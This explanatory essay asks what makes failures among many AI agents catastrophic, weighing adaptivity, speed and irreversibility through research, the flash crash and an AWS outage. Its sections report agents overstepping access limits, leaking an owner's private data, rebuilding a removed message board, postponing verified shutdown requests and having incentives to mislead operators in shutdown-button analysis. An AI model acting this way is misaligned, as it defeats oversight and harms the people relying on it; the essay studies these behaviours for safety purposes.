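# Speed, irreversibility or adaptivity: what would make a failure among many AI agents catastrophic

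## The question: what happens when someone tries to stop it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on its own over many steps, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions. Most agents in use combine a large language model with software that connects it to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. The agent plans a step, carries it out, observes the result and plans again. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents from ordinary automated workflows by this cycle, because it allows the system to change strategy when the first attempt fails.

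Organisations now run agents in groups, and agents from different organisations have started to deal with each other. A group can fail even when every agent in it is safe on its own, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warned in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. Their list of failures includes errors that spread from agent to agent and conversations that go round in circles. Most such failures are nuisances, and the dispute is over what would make one catastrophic.

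On one view, whether a failure among many AI agents is catastrophic depends on what happens when someone tries to stop it. Some processes end when a person or a safety device cuts them off, but a system pursuing a goal may find another way to reach it. Critics reply that some damage happens before anyone can react, that some outlasts its cause, and that many systems with goals are easy enough to stop.

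### A loop that did little harm

In early 2026, researchers gave six agents email accounts, file storage, unrestricted command-line access and places on a Discord chat server. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks interacting with them, some helpfully and some trying to cause trouble. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that tested whether someone could talk agents into an endless loop. A researcher who did not own the agents told two of them, Ash and Flux, to act as relays, each replying to the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The researcher did not tell them when to stop, and they kept going.

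Shapira and colleagues first reported that the exchange ran for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text), enough to fill a short novel. A version of the paper that links its claims to the raw chat logs says the exchange lasted about one hour on 8 February, after which the two agents shut down their own scheduled relay jobs. The one-hour figure is better because anyone can check it against the logs. It also means that nobody stepped in to end the exchange, whereas the owner had to in the nine-day account.

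The experiment grew out of a false alarm. The owner had earlier seen the agents answering each other, panicked, and taken Flux down, which worked immediately. It then emerged that a user had been prompting the agents every few messages, so they had not been in an endless loop.

The relay conversation is a small example of a runaway loop, a self-reinforcing chain of reactions among automated systems that none of them is trying to produce. Each message triggered the next, and neither agent was trying to keep the conversation going. The example is imperfect because the agents developed a shared purpose during that hour. They began designing a protocol for coordinating with each other, and Flux set up a background job to check for new messages indefinitely. Runaway loops can also form among much simpler programs and with much higher stakes, as in the 2010 flash crash, when US share prices plunged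 and largely recovered within about half an hour.

Loops of this kind are a recognised software fault. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that searches an agent's source code for paths that can repeat costly actions with no effective limit. Across 6,549 agent projects, it flagged 74 suspected faults, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. That is fewer than one project in a hundred, but the tool finds only loops that are visible in the code, so the real share could well be higher. In one case, the program kept calling the model as long as its replies contained a request for another web search, and nothing else could end the loop.

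The usual remedy is a circuit breaker, an automatic rule that pauses or cuts off activity when a measured quantity crosses a limit. For agents, the limit may be a number of turns, a time or a budget. Popular toolkits for building agents already offer such limits, but Hou and colleagues point out that developers leave them out, set them too high to have any effect, or attach them to a part of the program other than the one repeating. For example, a cap on the retries of a single tool does not stop a loop that runs through the whole conversation.

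### Agents that look for another way

Ash and Flux can be compared with agents that meet an obstacle while they have a task to finish. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents routine computer and web tasks and put harmless faults in their way, such as a missing file, a dead link or a refused permission. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with a fault, the agent showed unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity as it tried to recover. In half of these cases it did not report this to the user. One agent, faced with a dead link to a text file on a researcher's website, guessed at variants of the address, searched web archives, found the researcher's code repositories and read every text file in them.

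These agents are goal-seekers, meaning systems that choose actions based on whether those actions bring about some result. The result can be as modest as a summary of a text file. A goal-seeker need not be conscious or malicious, and it may be quite weak.

One of the faults is a small circuit breaker, in which a website that receives too many requests refuses further ones for a while. Among agents running OpenAI's GPT-5, Jha and colleagues counted attempts to circumvent access restrictions in 17 of 18 runs with this fault when the agents used one set of surrounding software, and in 2 of 18 when they used another. So an agent's persistence depends on more than the model.

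This result is weak evidence that agents would defy people, because nobody in these experiments told the agents to stop, and an agent that works around a dead link might still obey its owner immediately. It is better evidence about automatic stops, which often reach an agent as just another error message. An agent trained to get past errors has little reason to treat that message differently.

### Three outcomes of an intervention

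An intervention is any act, by a person or an automatic device, meant to halt or contain a failure. People who say a failure "responds to intervention" may have different outcomes in mind.

In the ordinary case, someone takes an agent offline, the messages stop and do not resume, and any damage stops growing. Most software faults are like this.

A process may also be adaptive, meaning that it tends to reach the same result by a different route when its current one is blocked. During the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, agents under test at OpenAI rebuilt an unauthorised message board by a new method after a repair had wiped the old one. When operators intervene in such a process, they see the activity stop, just as in the ordinary case, and learn only later whether it has stopped for good.

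However, activity can continue after an intervention without any adaptivity. In another of the looping experiments, a researcher asked Ash to keep a timestamp in a file up to date and to watch that file for staleness. Ash started two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete. If the owner had then closed the chat, the scripts would have kept running. The owner would have missed a component, but the system would not have found a new way to continue. A better inventory of what is running would fix that problem, but it would not help against a system that builds replacements for what is shut down.

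Finally, harm can continue after the process that caused it has stopped. Such harm is irreversible if nobody can repair it with a reasonable amount of money and effort. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent called Jarvis gave a stranger the contents of its simulated owner's emails, including a Social Security number and a bank account number. Shutting Jarvis down afterwards would have prevented the next leak but not undone that one. More generally, Reid and colleagues point out that once an agent has sent data or committed to an action outside its organisation, the organisation cannot reverse this alone, and any remedy takes as long as the people and courts involved need. Irreversibility is a matter of degree, because some harms are harder to repair than others. A bank can issue a new account number in a day, whereas replacing a Social Security number is much harder.

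Speed also matters, because an intervention can arrive too late. Response time runs from the start of a failure until an intervention takes effect, so it includes the time taken to detect the failure. A team that can shut a system down in ten seconds but needs a week to notice the fault has a response time of a week. Reid and colleagues count it as a risk in itself when agents act faster than human reviewers can check them. A failure that a single command would end can therefore still do all its damage before anyone gives the command.

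All of this assumes that somebody can intervene. Within one company, somebody usually can. But Reid and colleagues note that no single operator can halt a failure that spreads through infrastructure many organisations share.

### Three senses of "the deciding factor"

The word "decides" causes at least as much trouble. Here, C stands for a catastrophe and F for some factor, such as adaptivity, in a given set of failures.

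- F is necessary if no catastrophe happens without it: P(F | C) = 1.
- F is sufficient if every failure that has it becomes a catastrophe: P(C | F) = 1.
- F is the best single predictor if knowing whether it is present tells you more about whether C will follow than any other single fact would. A factor can be the best predictor while being neither necessary nor sufficient.

In an invented example, a country records 1,000 serious failures among AI agents. In 100 of them the process was adaptive, meaning it found another route after someone blocked it, and 8 of those ended in catastrophe. Of the other 900, only 2 ended in catastrophe, both because the damage was complete within seconds. An insurer concludes from these records that adaptivity decides the outcome, because the chance of catastrophe is 8% with it and about 0.2% without it, a ratio of 36, and no other recorded factor separates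 the cases as well. An engineer disagrees, because two catastrophes happened without adaptivity and operators contained 92 of the adaptive failures.

The insurer and the engineer agree about every one of the thousand cases. The insurer means "best predictor", which is the right sense for setting a premium. The engineer means "necessary" or "sufficient", and needs to, because the engineer wants to know whether a country that eliminated adaptive agents would then be safe. (It would not. It would still have had two catastrophes.)

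The answer can also change while the agents stay the same. Suppose operators install faster circuit breakers that would have caught the two rapid failures. All the remaining catastrophes involve adaptivity, so adaptivity is necessary in the new records. A claim that some factor decides whether a failure is catastrophic is therefore partly a claim about which defences are in place, and people who picture different defences will disagree about it even if they mean the same thing by "decides".

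### The bar for catastrophe, and the views

"Catastrophic" here means causing harm on a national scale or larger. A countrywide payment outage that lasts until shops run out of food would qualify, but a company losing its database would not. Nothing that happened to Ash, Flux or Jarvis came close to that scale. Evidence about catastrophe has to come from smaller failures among agents and from markets and power grids, where automatic systems have a longer record. Applying that evidence to harm on a national scale requires inference at each step.

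Five views compete to explain what would carry a failure that far. Some of them are compatible once "decides" has a definite sense.

- Adaptivity decides, because a runaway loop ends when someone cuts it off, while a capable goal-seeker finds another route and goes on doing damage.
- Speed decides, because a process with no goal at all can do catastrophic damage within the response time, and its behaviour after the intervention then hardly matters.
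- Irreversibility decides, because a failure becomes a catastrophe when it passes the point of no return, the amount of damage beyond which recovery is no longer possible, however promptly the process then stops.
- Competition can resist intervention without anyone intending the result, because rivals who fear falling behind can sustain an agent-agnostic process, one that continues whichever agents carry out its steps, so that stopping one of them does not stop it.
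- Weak goal-seekers can still be stopped, because a system with limited abilities, narrow aims or a dependence on resources that others control may get round several barriers and then fail at the next.

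## The view that adaptivity decides

People who hold this view distinguish failures by why each step happens. In a runaway loop, each step causes the next. Ash replied because a message from Flux had arrived, so a cap on messages would have ended the exchange. A goal-seeker takes a step because it ranks that step above its other options. If someone blocks the step, the goal-seeker can still take the option it ranked second.

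Adaptivity matters for catastrophe because many people and devices in a country would intervene before a failure reached national scale. A process that ends at the first effective block is unlikely to get that far. A process that selects its actions by their results could get past one block after another, and on this view little else could do so reliably.

### Why a ban leaves the next-best option

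Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, set out the argument in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment. It goes roughly like this:

1. A system scores its options and takes the best one, X.
2. People dislike X and ban it, either with a penalty or with a physical block.
3. The ban does not change why X scored well. Options that resemble X share most of the features that made it attractive, so they probably score well too.
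4. The system moves to the best option that the ban fails to cover, which is often very similar to X.
5. People ban that one as well, and the cycle repeats for as long as some option near X is missing from their list.

Suppose a cleaning robot rushes its work and knocks over a white vase. Its owner forbids it to break white vases, and on the next run it breaks a blue one. The owner forbids that too, and it breaks a red one. The robot was breaking vases because rushing scored well, and rules about colours don't change how it is scored.

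Banning an agent's preferred action can leave it with an alternative that it rates almost as highly. Suppose an agent has to fetch a report that it has no permission to read. It scores borrowing a colleague's login at 0.95, reading an old copy on a backup server at 0.93, asking a second agent that has access at 0.90, and requesting permission and waiting at 0.60. If the operator bans borrowed logins, the agent goes to the backup server instead, and its score falls by only 0.02. To get the agent to request permission, the operator would have to think of all three other routes and ban them.

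Arbital's example is a system whose goal is human happiness. The programmers catch it planning to give people heroin and add a penalty for that. It turns to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that is on nobody's list, then to paying humans to administer heroin, then to an advertising campaign for voluntary use. After the last patch it seems fine and goes back to helping landladies with the garbage. Then it becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and it finds a way to alter brains directly. Each patch works for a time because no other bad option is yet within the system's reach. The quiet period before the end is worrying because a system that has run out of bad options for now looks just like one that has been fixed.

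The argument applies only if the system searches for whatever meets its criterion, the options are too numerous for anyone to survey, and the designers cannot state exactly what they want. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition because anyone can check all nine squares and confirm that none is a near-substitute for the centre. Chess has too many options to survey, but it fails the third condition because programmers can state exactly what counts as winning, so they don't need to keep adding patches. Most work that people give to AI agents meets both conditions. A computer network, for example, has more routes through it than its administrators have listed, and nobody knows how to specify in full what "without doing anything I would object to" rules out. People behave similarly when a government closes a profitable loophole and those using it move to the nearest scheme that is still technically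 legal.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied beneath the Arbital entry that sensible people would not build a system to maximise one thing and add ad hoc penalties for bad solutions, because such a design looks doomed. In response, Yudkowsky identified the main point of disagreement as whether advanced systems will search for the maximum of anything over a rich set of options.

The evidence since then partly supports each of them. Language models learn ordinary concepts, so a person who tells one to leave the white vase alone would rarely need to mention the blue one. That rules out the silliest cases. But developers also train agents to finish tasks, and operators then surround them with permissions, rate limits and refusals, which in effect tell them to finish the task except by certain routes. When Jha and colleagues blocked agents with faults like these, many looked for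 a route that was still open. Calling this maximisation would be too strong, but the agents were searching, which is enough for the argument.

### Two definitions that make adaptivity the mark of a goal

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) treats goal-seeking as a physical property. Flint calls a system optimising if it tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley is an optimising system because it rolls to the bottom wherever it starts, but a group of moving billiard balls is not, because displacing one changes where they all come to rest.

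A ball rolling into a valley stops if it meets a barrier, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over. Flint places the ball alone and the ball with the robot on a continuous scale of robustness, measured by how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand and how large they can be. But the robot also adds a weakness, because a cut wire or a few altered bits of code can disable it or even reverse its goal, whereas hardly any change that small would keep a ball from rolling downhill.

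Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a different test in *Discovering Agents*. Agents, in their broad sense, are systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three icy squares. It reaches the side it chooses 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right and is otherwise on the left. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If someone changes the 90% to 10%, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this test, because it would do nothing differently if the pipe were wider.

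The two tests give different answers for familiar systems.

| System | Does it return to its target after a disturbance? | Would it act differently if its actions had different effects? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat with its heater and room | Yes if someone opens a window, no if someone unplugs the heater | No: with a cooler in place of the heater, it would go on making a cold room colder |
| Bank run | Within limits: closing one branch sends depositors to another, but a credible guarantee ends the run | Each depositor would, but the run as a whole would not |
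| Planning agent | Yes, for many kinds of obstacle | Yes, as long as it can observe results and replan |

The thermostat's second answer changes if we count its designers as part of the system, since they would have built it differently for a cooler. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most policies learned by trial and error and then frozen. The frozen policy will not adapt, but the training process would have produced a different one under different conditions. An operator who switches off such a system leaves that process in place, and a replacement trained on the same objective may learn to get round the new restriction. Agents built on language models usually have frozen parameters too, but they read the results of their actions and replan, so they can pass the test within a single task.

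The bank run is the awkward case. Depositors withdraw their money because they fear that others will empty the bank first. They are goal-seekers, and yet the run is a runaway loop, because none of them wants the bank to fail and nobody would look for another way to ruin it if the run ended. Their adaptivity helps a regulator who removes the reason for withdrawing, and frustrates one who only closes a branch. A failure among AI agents could work the same way. Finding that every agent in it pursues a goal would not establish that the failure pursues one. (Competition can also make a process persist without anyone aiming at that, which is the basis of a separate view.)

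Kenton and colleagues' test gives more support than Flint's scale to the claim that a loop and a goal-seeker differ in kind. The strongest version of the view probably uses the test to determine whether a process would look for another route at all, and the scale to measure how many blocked routes it could get around. But a system that does well on either measure can still be easy to stop. Anyone who can reach the wiring of the robot in the valley, for example, can stop it, even though it can get past barriers.

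### EURISKO and the people who ran the tournament

In 1981 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, won a national war-game tournament with a fleet of imaginary spaceships that he had designed with his program EURISKO. Each player designed a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits, following more than a hundred pages of rules. *Nature of Heuristics III* (Lenat, 1983) describes how EURISKO altered fleets, tested them against each other in simulated battles, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. Most entrants brought about 20 ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It also included a tiny, agile ship that ordinary weapons could not hit, an idea that came from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat outlived the rest of its fleet. If Lenat was losing, he could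 leave that ship in the front line, withdraw and repair the others, and in effect start the battle again.

In response, the organisers prohibited repairs, which made the unhittable ship nearly useless, and slowed a manoeuvre in which damaged warships swapped places with fuel ships at the rear. They also outlawed a fighter that could fly itself into battle without a carrier. Lenat reports that these changes introduced more loopholes than they removed. One new loophole favoured a ship that sank itself when damaged, so that it would not slow the fleet. EURISKO won again in 1982 with a fleet made up mostly of very fast ships with no armour.

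That second fleet makes "nearest" harder to define. It worked much like the first, by exploiting quirks in the rules, but looked almost the opposite, so organisers looking for variants of the 1981 fleet would have missed it.

Short notice also became less of an obstacle to EURISKO. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) quotes Lenat as saying that the organisers announced the final 1982 rules only a week or so before the event. In the first year, that would have been too little time for the program to settle on a winning design. By the second, it had general lessons to draw on, such as that the best choice was usually close to an extreme but not at it. Many of its specific designs had become illegal, but most of the general lessons still held.

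The organisers stopped EURISKO by telling Lenat that they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983. He had been looking forward to that year's new rules, but he did not want the event to end, so he stayed out. EURISKO could not counter this because its search covered only fleets, and not the people who decided whether it could compete. People who control the game can beat a weak goal-seeker without writing a rule that it cannot exploit.

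It is unclear how much of this the program did itself. Lenat reviewed its output after about every 12 hours of running time, discarding ideas he thought bad and rewarding ones he liked, and he gave himself 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%. A LessWrong post, *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, suggests that the game may have been vulnerable to anyone who simulated many battles on a computer. If so, EURISKO is poor evidence of machine ingenuity but better evidence for the argument about bans, because that argument would then require only a search and a long enough rulebook. Lenat and the program also did the adapting together, since someone had to enter the new rules and run the program.

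### What a successful stop teaches

Engineers who stop a runaway loop learn how it works and can check other programs for the same fault. A limit on the web-search loop that Hou and colleagues found would still work next year, because the program doesn't adapt to get around it.

With loops, a record of past successes is therefore good evidence. If 20 stops out of 20 have worked, the probability that the next one fails is 1/(20 + 2), or about 4.5%, by Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a chance from a run of trials. The formula assumes that the next case comes from the same pool as the others, which is false for a goal-seeker. After 20 blocks, its next attempt has to use a route that all of them missed, so it comes from the untested part of the pool. The true probability of failure might be lower than 4.5%, if hardly any routes are left, or very much higher.

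Memory makes this worse. EURISKO carried its general lessons into the second tournament, while the organisers' bans addressed the previous year's fleet. The same could happen with an agent that keeps notes, or when a developer trains the next model on records of the last one.

An important exception is a block on something every route needs, such as computing power or, in EURISKO's case, a place in the tournament. Such a block works against new routes as well as old ones. Anyone defending against a goal-seeker should want to know which of their past successes were of this sort, because the others are weaker evidence of future success than they seem.

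### Getting round obstacles and accepting a stop

An agent can be very good at getting round obstacles and still stop when its operator tells it to. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. At a minimum, it must tolerate their attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it must not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and it must preserve its creators' ability to shut it down, even when it builds new systems. A corrigible agent that finds a dead link tries another address, but it stops when its operator tells it to and does not pass the task to a second agent.

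If such agents are possible, adaptivity alone does not determine whether a failure becomes a catastrophe. The view would have to be limited to agents that treat the intervention itself as another obstacle.

Researchers can measure this separately from skill at the task. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, took records of agents at work, inserted a request to stop partway through, and gave the model a way to verify that the request came from its trusted operator. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. The highest failure rate for any one model was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. Four of the seven models failed in at most 1.1% of tests on each set of benchmark tasks and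 always complied in the developer sessions.

Those rates are low for one agent but less reassuring for many. If each of 100 agents independently ignored a request to stop 1.4% of the time, all of them would stop only about 24% of the time (0.986 to the power of 100). This is some way from a catastrophe, because an operator could repeat the request or cut off any agents that kept going.

Some of the failures look like what the view predicts. In the developer sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the request and learned that it was genuine. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, verified one scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had not yet submitted its finished fix. It also took a warning about its token budget as a reason to hurry, although the warning included an order to stop. Other failures were closer to clumsiness. In nearly a fifth of the annotated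 non-compliant responses in the developer sessions, the model agreed to stop and then chose the action for postponing.

Without the option to verify, non-compliance on the command-line tasks rose from 0% to 23% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake stop requests in files that the agents had to read. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of the 32 requests, and Qwen obeyed none. Agents that obey anyone's stop request are easy to sabotage, but if they ignore unsigned requests, they may ignore a real one from their owner.

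These numbers are weaker evidence about the hardest cases, because no model in the benchmark tests had a real chance to disable whatever would have stopped it. The models responded to recorded histories, and nobody executed the commands they proposed.

### Why the combination is hard to specify

Soares and colleagues reduce the problem to an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should stop when someone presses the button, but it should not prevent or cause the press. Any agents it builds should obey the button too, and otherwise it should do its job well. The obvious design rewards the agent for doing its task if nobody presses the button, and for shutting down if somebody does.

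The reward for shutting down is hard to set. Suppose the task is worth 10, shutting down is worth 4, and the chance that the shutdown button is pressed is 50%. The agent expects 7. If it can give up 1 of the task's value to mislead its operators and so cut the chance of a press to 10%, it expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so it gains by misleading them. Raising the shutdown reward to 20 reverses the incentive, so the agent gains by provoking a press, perhaps by doing something alarming.

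A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives in this example. A technique called utility indifference generalises this by continually adjusting the reward so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed. But an indifferent agent will not give up anything, however small, to keep the button working. For example, if it writes software to run heavy machinery, it has no reason to make the machinery obey a shutdown command. It also plans as if nobody will ever press the button. If a coin toss will bring it 10 for heads and nothing for tails, it would build a small arm to press the button on tails, because it assumes the button won't be pressed and so expects heads.

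Penalties for deception or for blocking the button face the same objection as bans, since the agent has a reason to look for methods they don't cover. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) later shows that no single reward function can meet all five demands across a broad class of problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) relaxes the demands by limiting them to specified circumstances and letting an agent encourage its own shutdown where its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

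These results concern agents that maximise a stated quantity. Developers do not build language models that way, and most of the models in the shutdown tests stopped nearly every time, so training may produce a habit of stopping that nobody can yet write as a formula. The difficulty also depends on how capable the agent is. Soares and colleagues think it is easy to make a simple agent stop when a button is pressed, and expect trouble only from an agent that can think of disabling the button, manipulating the people near it, or building a successor without a button.

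## The view that speed decides

Whether an agent would accept being stopped or try to get around it matters only if someone tries to stop it in time. People who think speed decides whether a failure is catastrophic expect the worst failures, including cascades with no goal, to be over before anyone tries to stop them.

The damage a cascade does before operators stop it depends on how fast the damage grows relative to how quickly they respond. Suppose the damage doubles every 30 seconds, and the operators need ten minutes to notice the failure, understand it and shut it down. The damage doubles 20 times, so it ends up about a million times as large as it began. If they respond in five minutes, it ends up about a thousand times as large. But if the damage doubles once a day, it grows by only about half a per cent in ten minutes.

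What engineers learn from stopping one runaway loop will help them with the next only if the first is survivable.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented example is the 2010 flash crash in the United States. The main account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staff of the CFTC and SEC, the agencies that regulate US futures and share trading. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited version of its summary.

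The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors were already nervous about the European debt crisis. Standing orders to buy E-Minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m., so a large sale was more likely than usual to move the price.

At 2:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale at least as large, the company had combined manual selling with programs that accounted for price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

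Many of the first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very fast and avoid holding much for long. Between 2:41 and 2:44 these firms sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, while trading nearly 140,000 in all. Their trading raised the volume, which made the fund company's program sell faster. The price fell by about 3% in four minutes.

Then the high-frequency traders began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. They traded more than 27,000 in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings. Standing buy orders shrank to $58 million, under 1% of the morning's level. The price fell another 1.7% in 15 seconds, about nine times as fast as before.

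At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased somewhat, buyers came back, and the price steadied when trading resumed. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with the rally that followed.

Other firms had meanwhile carried the fall into the share market by buying cheap E-Minis and selling the matching shares. According to *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (Schapiro, 2010), testimony to the US Senate by the head of the SEC, the Dow Jones index lost 573 points in five minutes and at 2:47 stood 9.16% below the previous day's close. It then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half and ended the day down 3.20%.

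Individual shares took longer to recover. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy had withdrawn, partly because their automatic pauses had stopped them trading at the same time. Some sell orders had no real buyers and went through at a penny a share. Firms returned once they had checked their data and systems, and by about 3:00 most prices were back to normal. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

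Nobody in this chain needed to want a crash. In 2015, however, US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large sell orders before the crash while planning to cancel them. Someone pursuing a goal may therefore have helped to start the cascade, even though the cascade itself had no goal.

### Why both sides can claim the flash crash

Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for CME Group, said that the E-Mini fell 12.75 points, or roughly 1.2%, in about half a second just before the pause. According to CME Group, the last 6 points took 5 milliseconds. Nobody can notice a fall, decide that it is an error and halt a market in that time, so someone who thinks that speed decides can say that only another machine was quick enough to do it.

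Someone who thinks that adaptivity decides can reply that a five-second pause was enough to stop the crash, and that no program tried another way to push prices down. The crash ended even though the fund company's program, whose sale had set it off, kept selling until about 2:51 while prices rose. The pause seems to have worked by interrupting the reactions among the other programs.

Both readings are correct. No person intervened at 2:45:28, but people had decided earlier that a certain kind of price movement should pause trading. A device already in place could easily stop the flash crash, but nobody who still had to react could have done so. How far the crash supports the claim that loops "stop when people intervene" depends on whether preparing a device in advance counts as intervening.

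It is also a single event, and nobody can test what would have happened without the pause. Prices might have recovered anyway once they were low enough to attract buyers. That seems quite likely for individual shares, which recovered without a common halt. CME Group also had an interest in praising its own safeguard, although the two regulators reached much the same conclusion.

### An outage that began at once and took a day to repair

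The crash took minutes to develop, but in October 2025 two automated processes at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, did their damage in a single step. They disrupted DynamoDB, a database service on which many other services depend, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). To reach DynamoDB, a program first looks up its address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses.

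AWS kept the directory entries up to date with two kinds of program. A Planner regularly wrote new plans that listed which machines should receive traffic. Three Enactors, working independently so that one could fail without harm, put those plans into effect. Two of the Enactors collided as follows:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force and began to apply it, but met unusually long delays.
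2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The second Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied. At the same time, the first Enactor wrote its old plan over the new one. Its earlier check was out of date by then.
4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in force. All the addresses for the database's main entry point in Northern Virginia disappeared with it.

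This happened at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. It also left the directory in a state where no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. They had identified the source of the problem by 12:38 a.m. and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., after 2 hours and 37 minutes.

That did not end the outage. The system that manages AWS's physical servers holds a short-term lease on each one, and many leases had expired while the database was unreachable. When the database came back, the system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, and each timeout added work to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 they cut the incoming work and began restarting selected machines, and by 5:28 the leases were back. Backlogs elsewhere kept some services impaired until 2:20 in the afternoon, about 14 and a half hours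 after the collision. A few database clusters took until the next morning. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reported that the messaging app Signal was down for hours.

Nothing in this failure actively worked against the repair. The lease system came closest, because it stayed stuck after the missing addresses had returned, but it was repeating the same failed step and recovered once engineers reduced its load. The engineers were slowed down because there were many dependent systems, each with its own backlog, and nobody had rehearsed the situation.

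A quicker team could have shortened the outage but could not have prevented it, because the addresses vanished all at once. For a failure like this, repair time matters more than how quickly anything can be halted. An outage does more harm the longer it lasts, and a population that could manage without a service for 14 hours might not manage for 14 days.

Neither the trading programs nor the Enactors were AI agents of the kind now in use, but they are good evidence for one part of the view, that a fast and damaging cascade requires very little intelligence.

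### Why late corrections can make things worse

Some systems, such as payment systems and power grids, have to keep running while operators correct them. Control theory, the mathematics of steering a system by feedback, gives a limit on how late those corrections can be and still work.

Suppose that x is the gap between a market price and what the asset is really worth. Left alone, the gap grows at rate a. Officials trade against it with strength k, but they act on what the gap was τ minutes earlier:

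x′(t) = a·x(t) − k·x(t−τ)

To close the gap, k must be larger than a, so that the correction outpaces the growth. But when the gap reaches zero, the officials are still responding to the gap of τ minutes ago, so they push the price too far the other way. They correct that error late as well, and if k is too large, each swing is bigger than the last.

*Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (2025) gives arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²) as the longest delay at which a correction of strength k still works. This limit is close to 1/a when k is barely larger than a, and falls towards zero as k increases. If the delay is 1/a or longer, no value of k works.

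For example, let the gap grow at 10% a minute, so that it doubles about every seven minutes. Then 1/a is 10 minutes.

| Age of the information, τ | aτ | Values of k that close the gap (per minute) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 0.1 | 0.10 to about 1.5 |
| 5 minutes | 0.5 | 0.10 to about 0.25 |
| 9 minutes | 0.9 | 0.10 to just under 0.12 |
| 10 minutes or more | 1 or more | None |

If their information is a minute old, the officials can get the strength badly wrong and still succeed. If it is nine minutes old, they have to get the strength almost exactly right, and in a real emergency they would probably not know *a* well enough to do so.

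This limit does not apply to a circuit breaker, which stops the growth instead of pushing against it. Operators who can halt the process only have to do so before the point of no return. If that point is 1,000 times the initial gap, they have ln(1,000)/0.1, or about 69 minutes. If they have to keep the process running, they need information less than 10 minutes old throughout. Being unable to turn a system off can therefore make a failure too fast for people to control, even if the system has not sped up.

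Operators can also do better by estimating how large the gap will be when their correction takes effect, allowing for corrections already on the way, instead of reacting to the old gap. *Finite-dimensional predictor-based feedback stabilization of a 1D linear reaction-diffusion equation* (2015) uses this method to design a controller that stabilises an unstable system despite a delay. In the example, officials who know that the gap was 100 ten minutes ago can work out that it would now be about 272 without their trades. But the accuracy of the prediction depends on their model. If the true growth rate is 12% a minute, the gap would be 332, and their estimate would be nearly a fifth too low.

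### What changes with many AI agents

Large groups of agents that adapt to each other may be hard to predict. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, treat such a group as a dynamical system, a set of quantities, including the agents' strategies, that change over time according to rules. Besides feedback loops, the group may go through cycles without settling down, or change its behaviour abruptly after a small change from outside. It may also be chaotic, which means that tiny differences at the start lead to very different outcomes. In some theoretical models of agents that learn, chaos becomes the norm as the number of agents grows.

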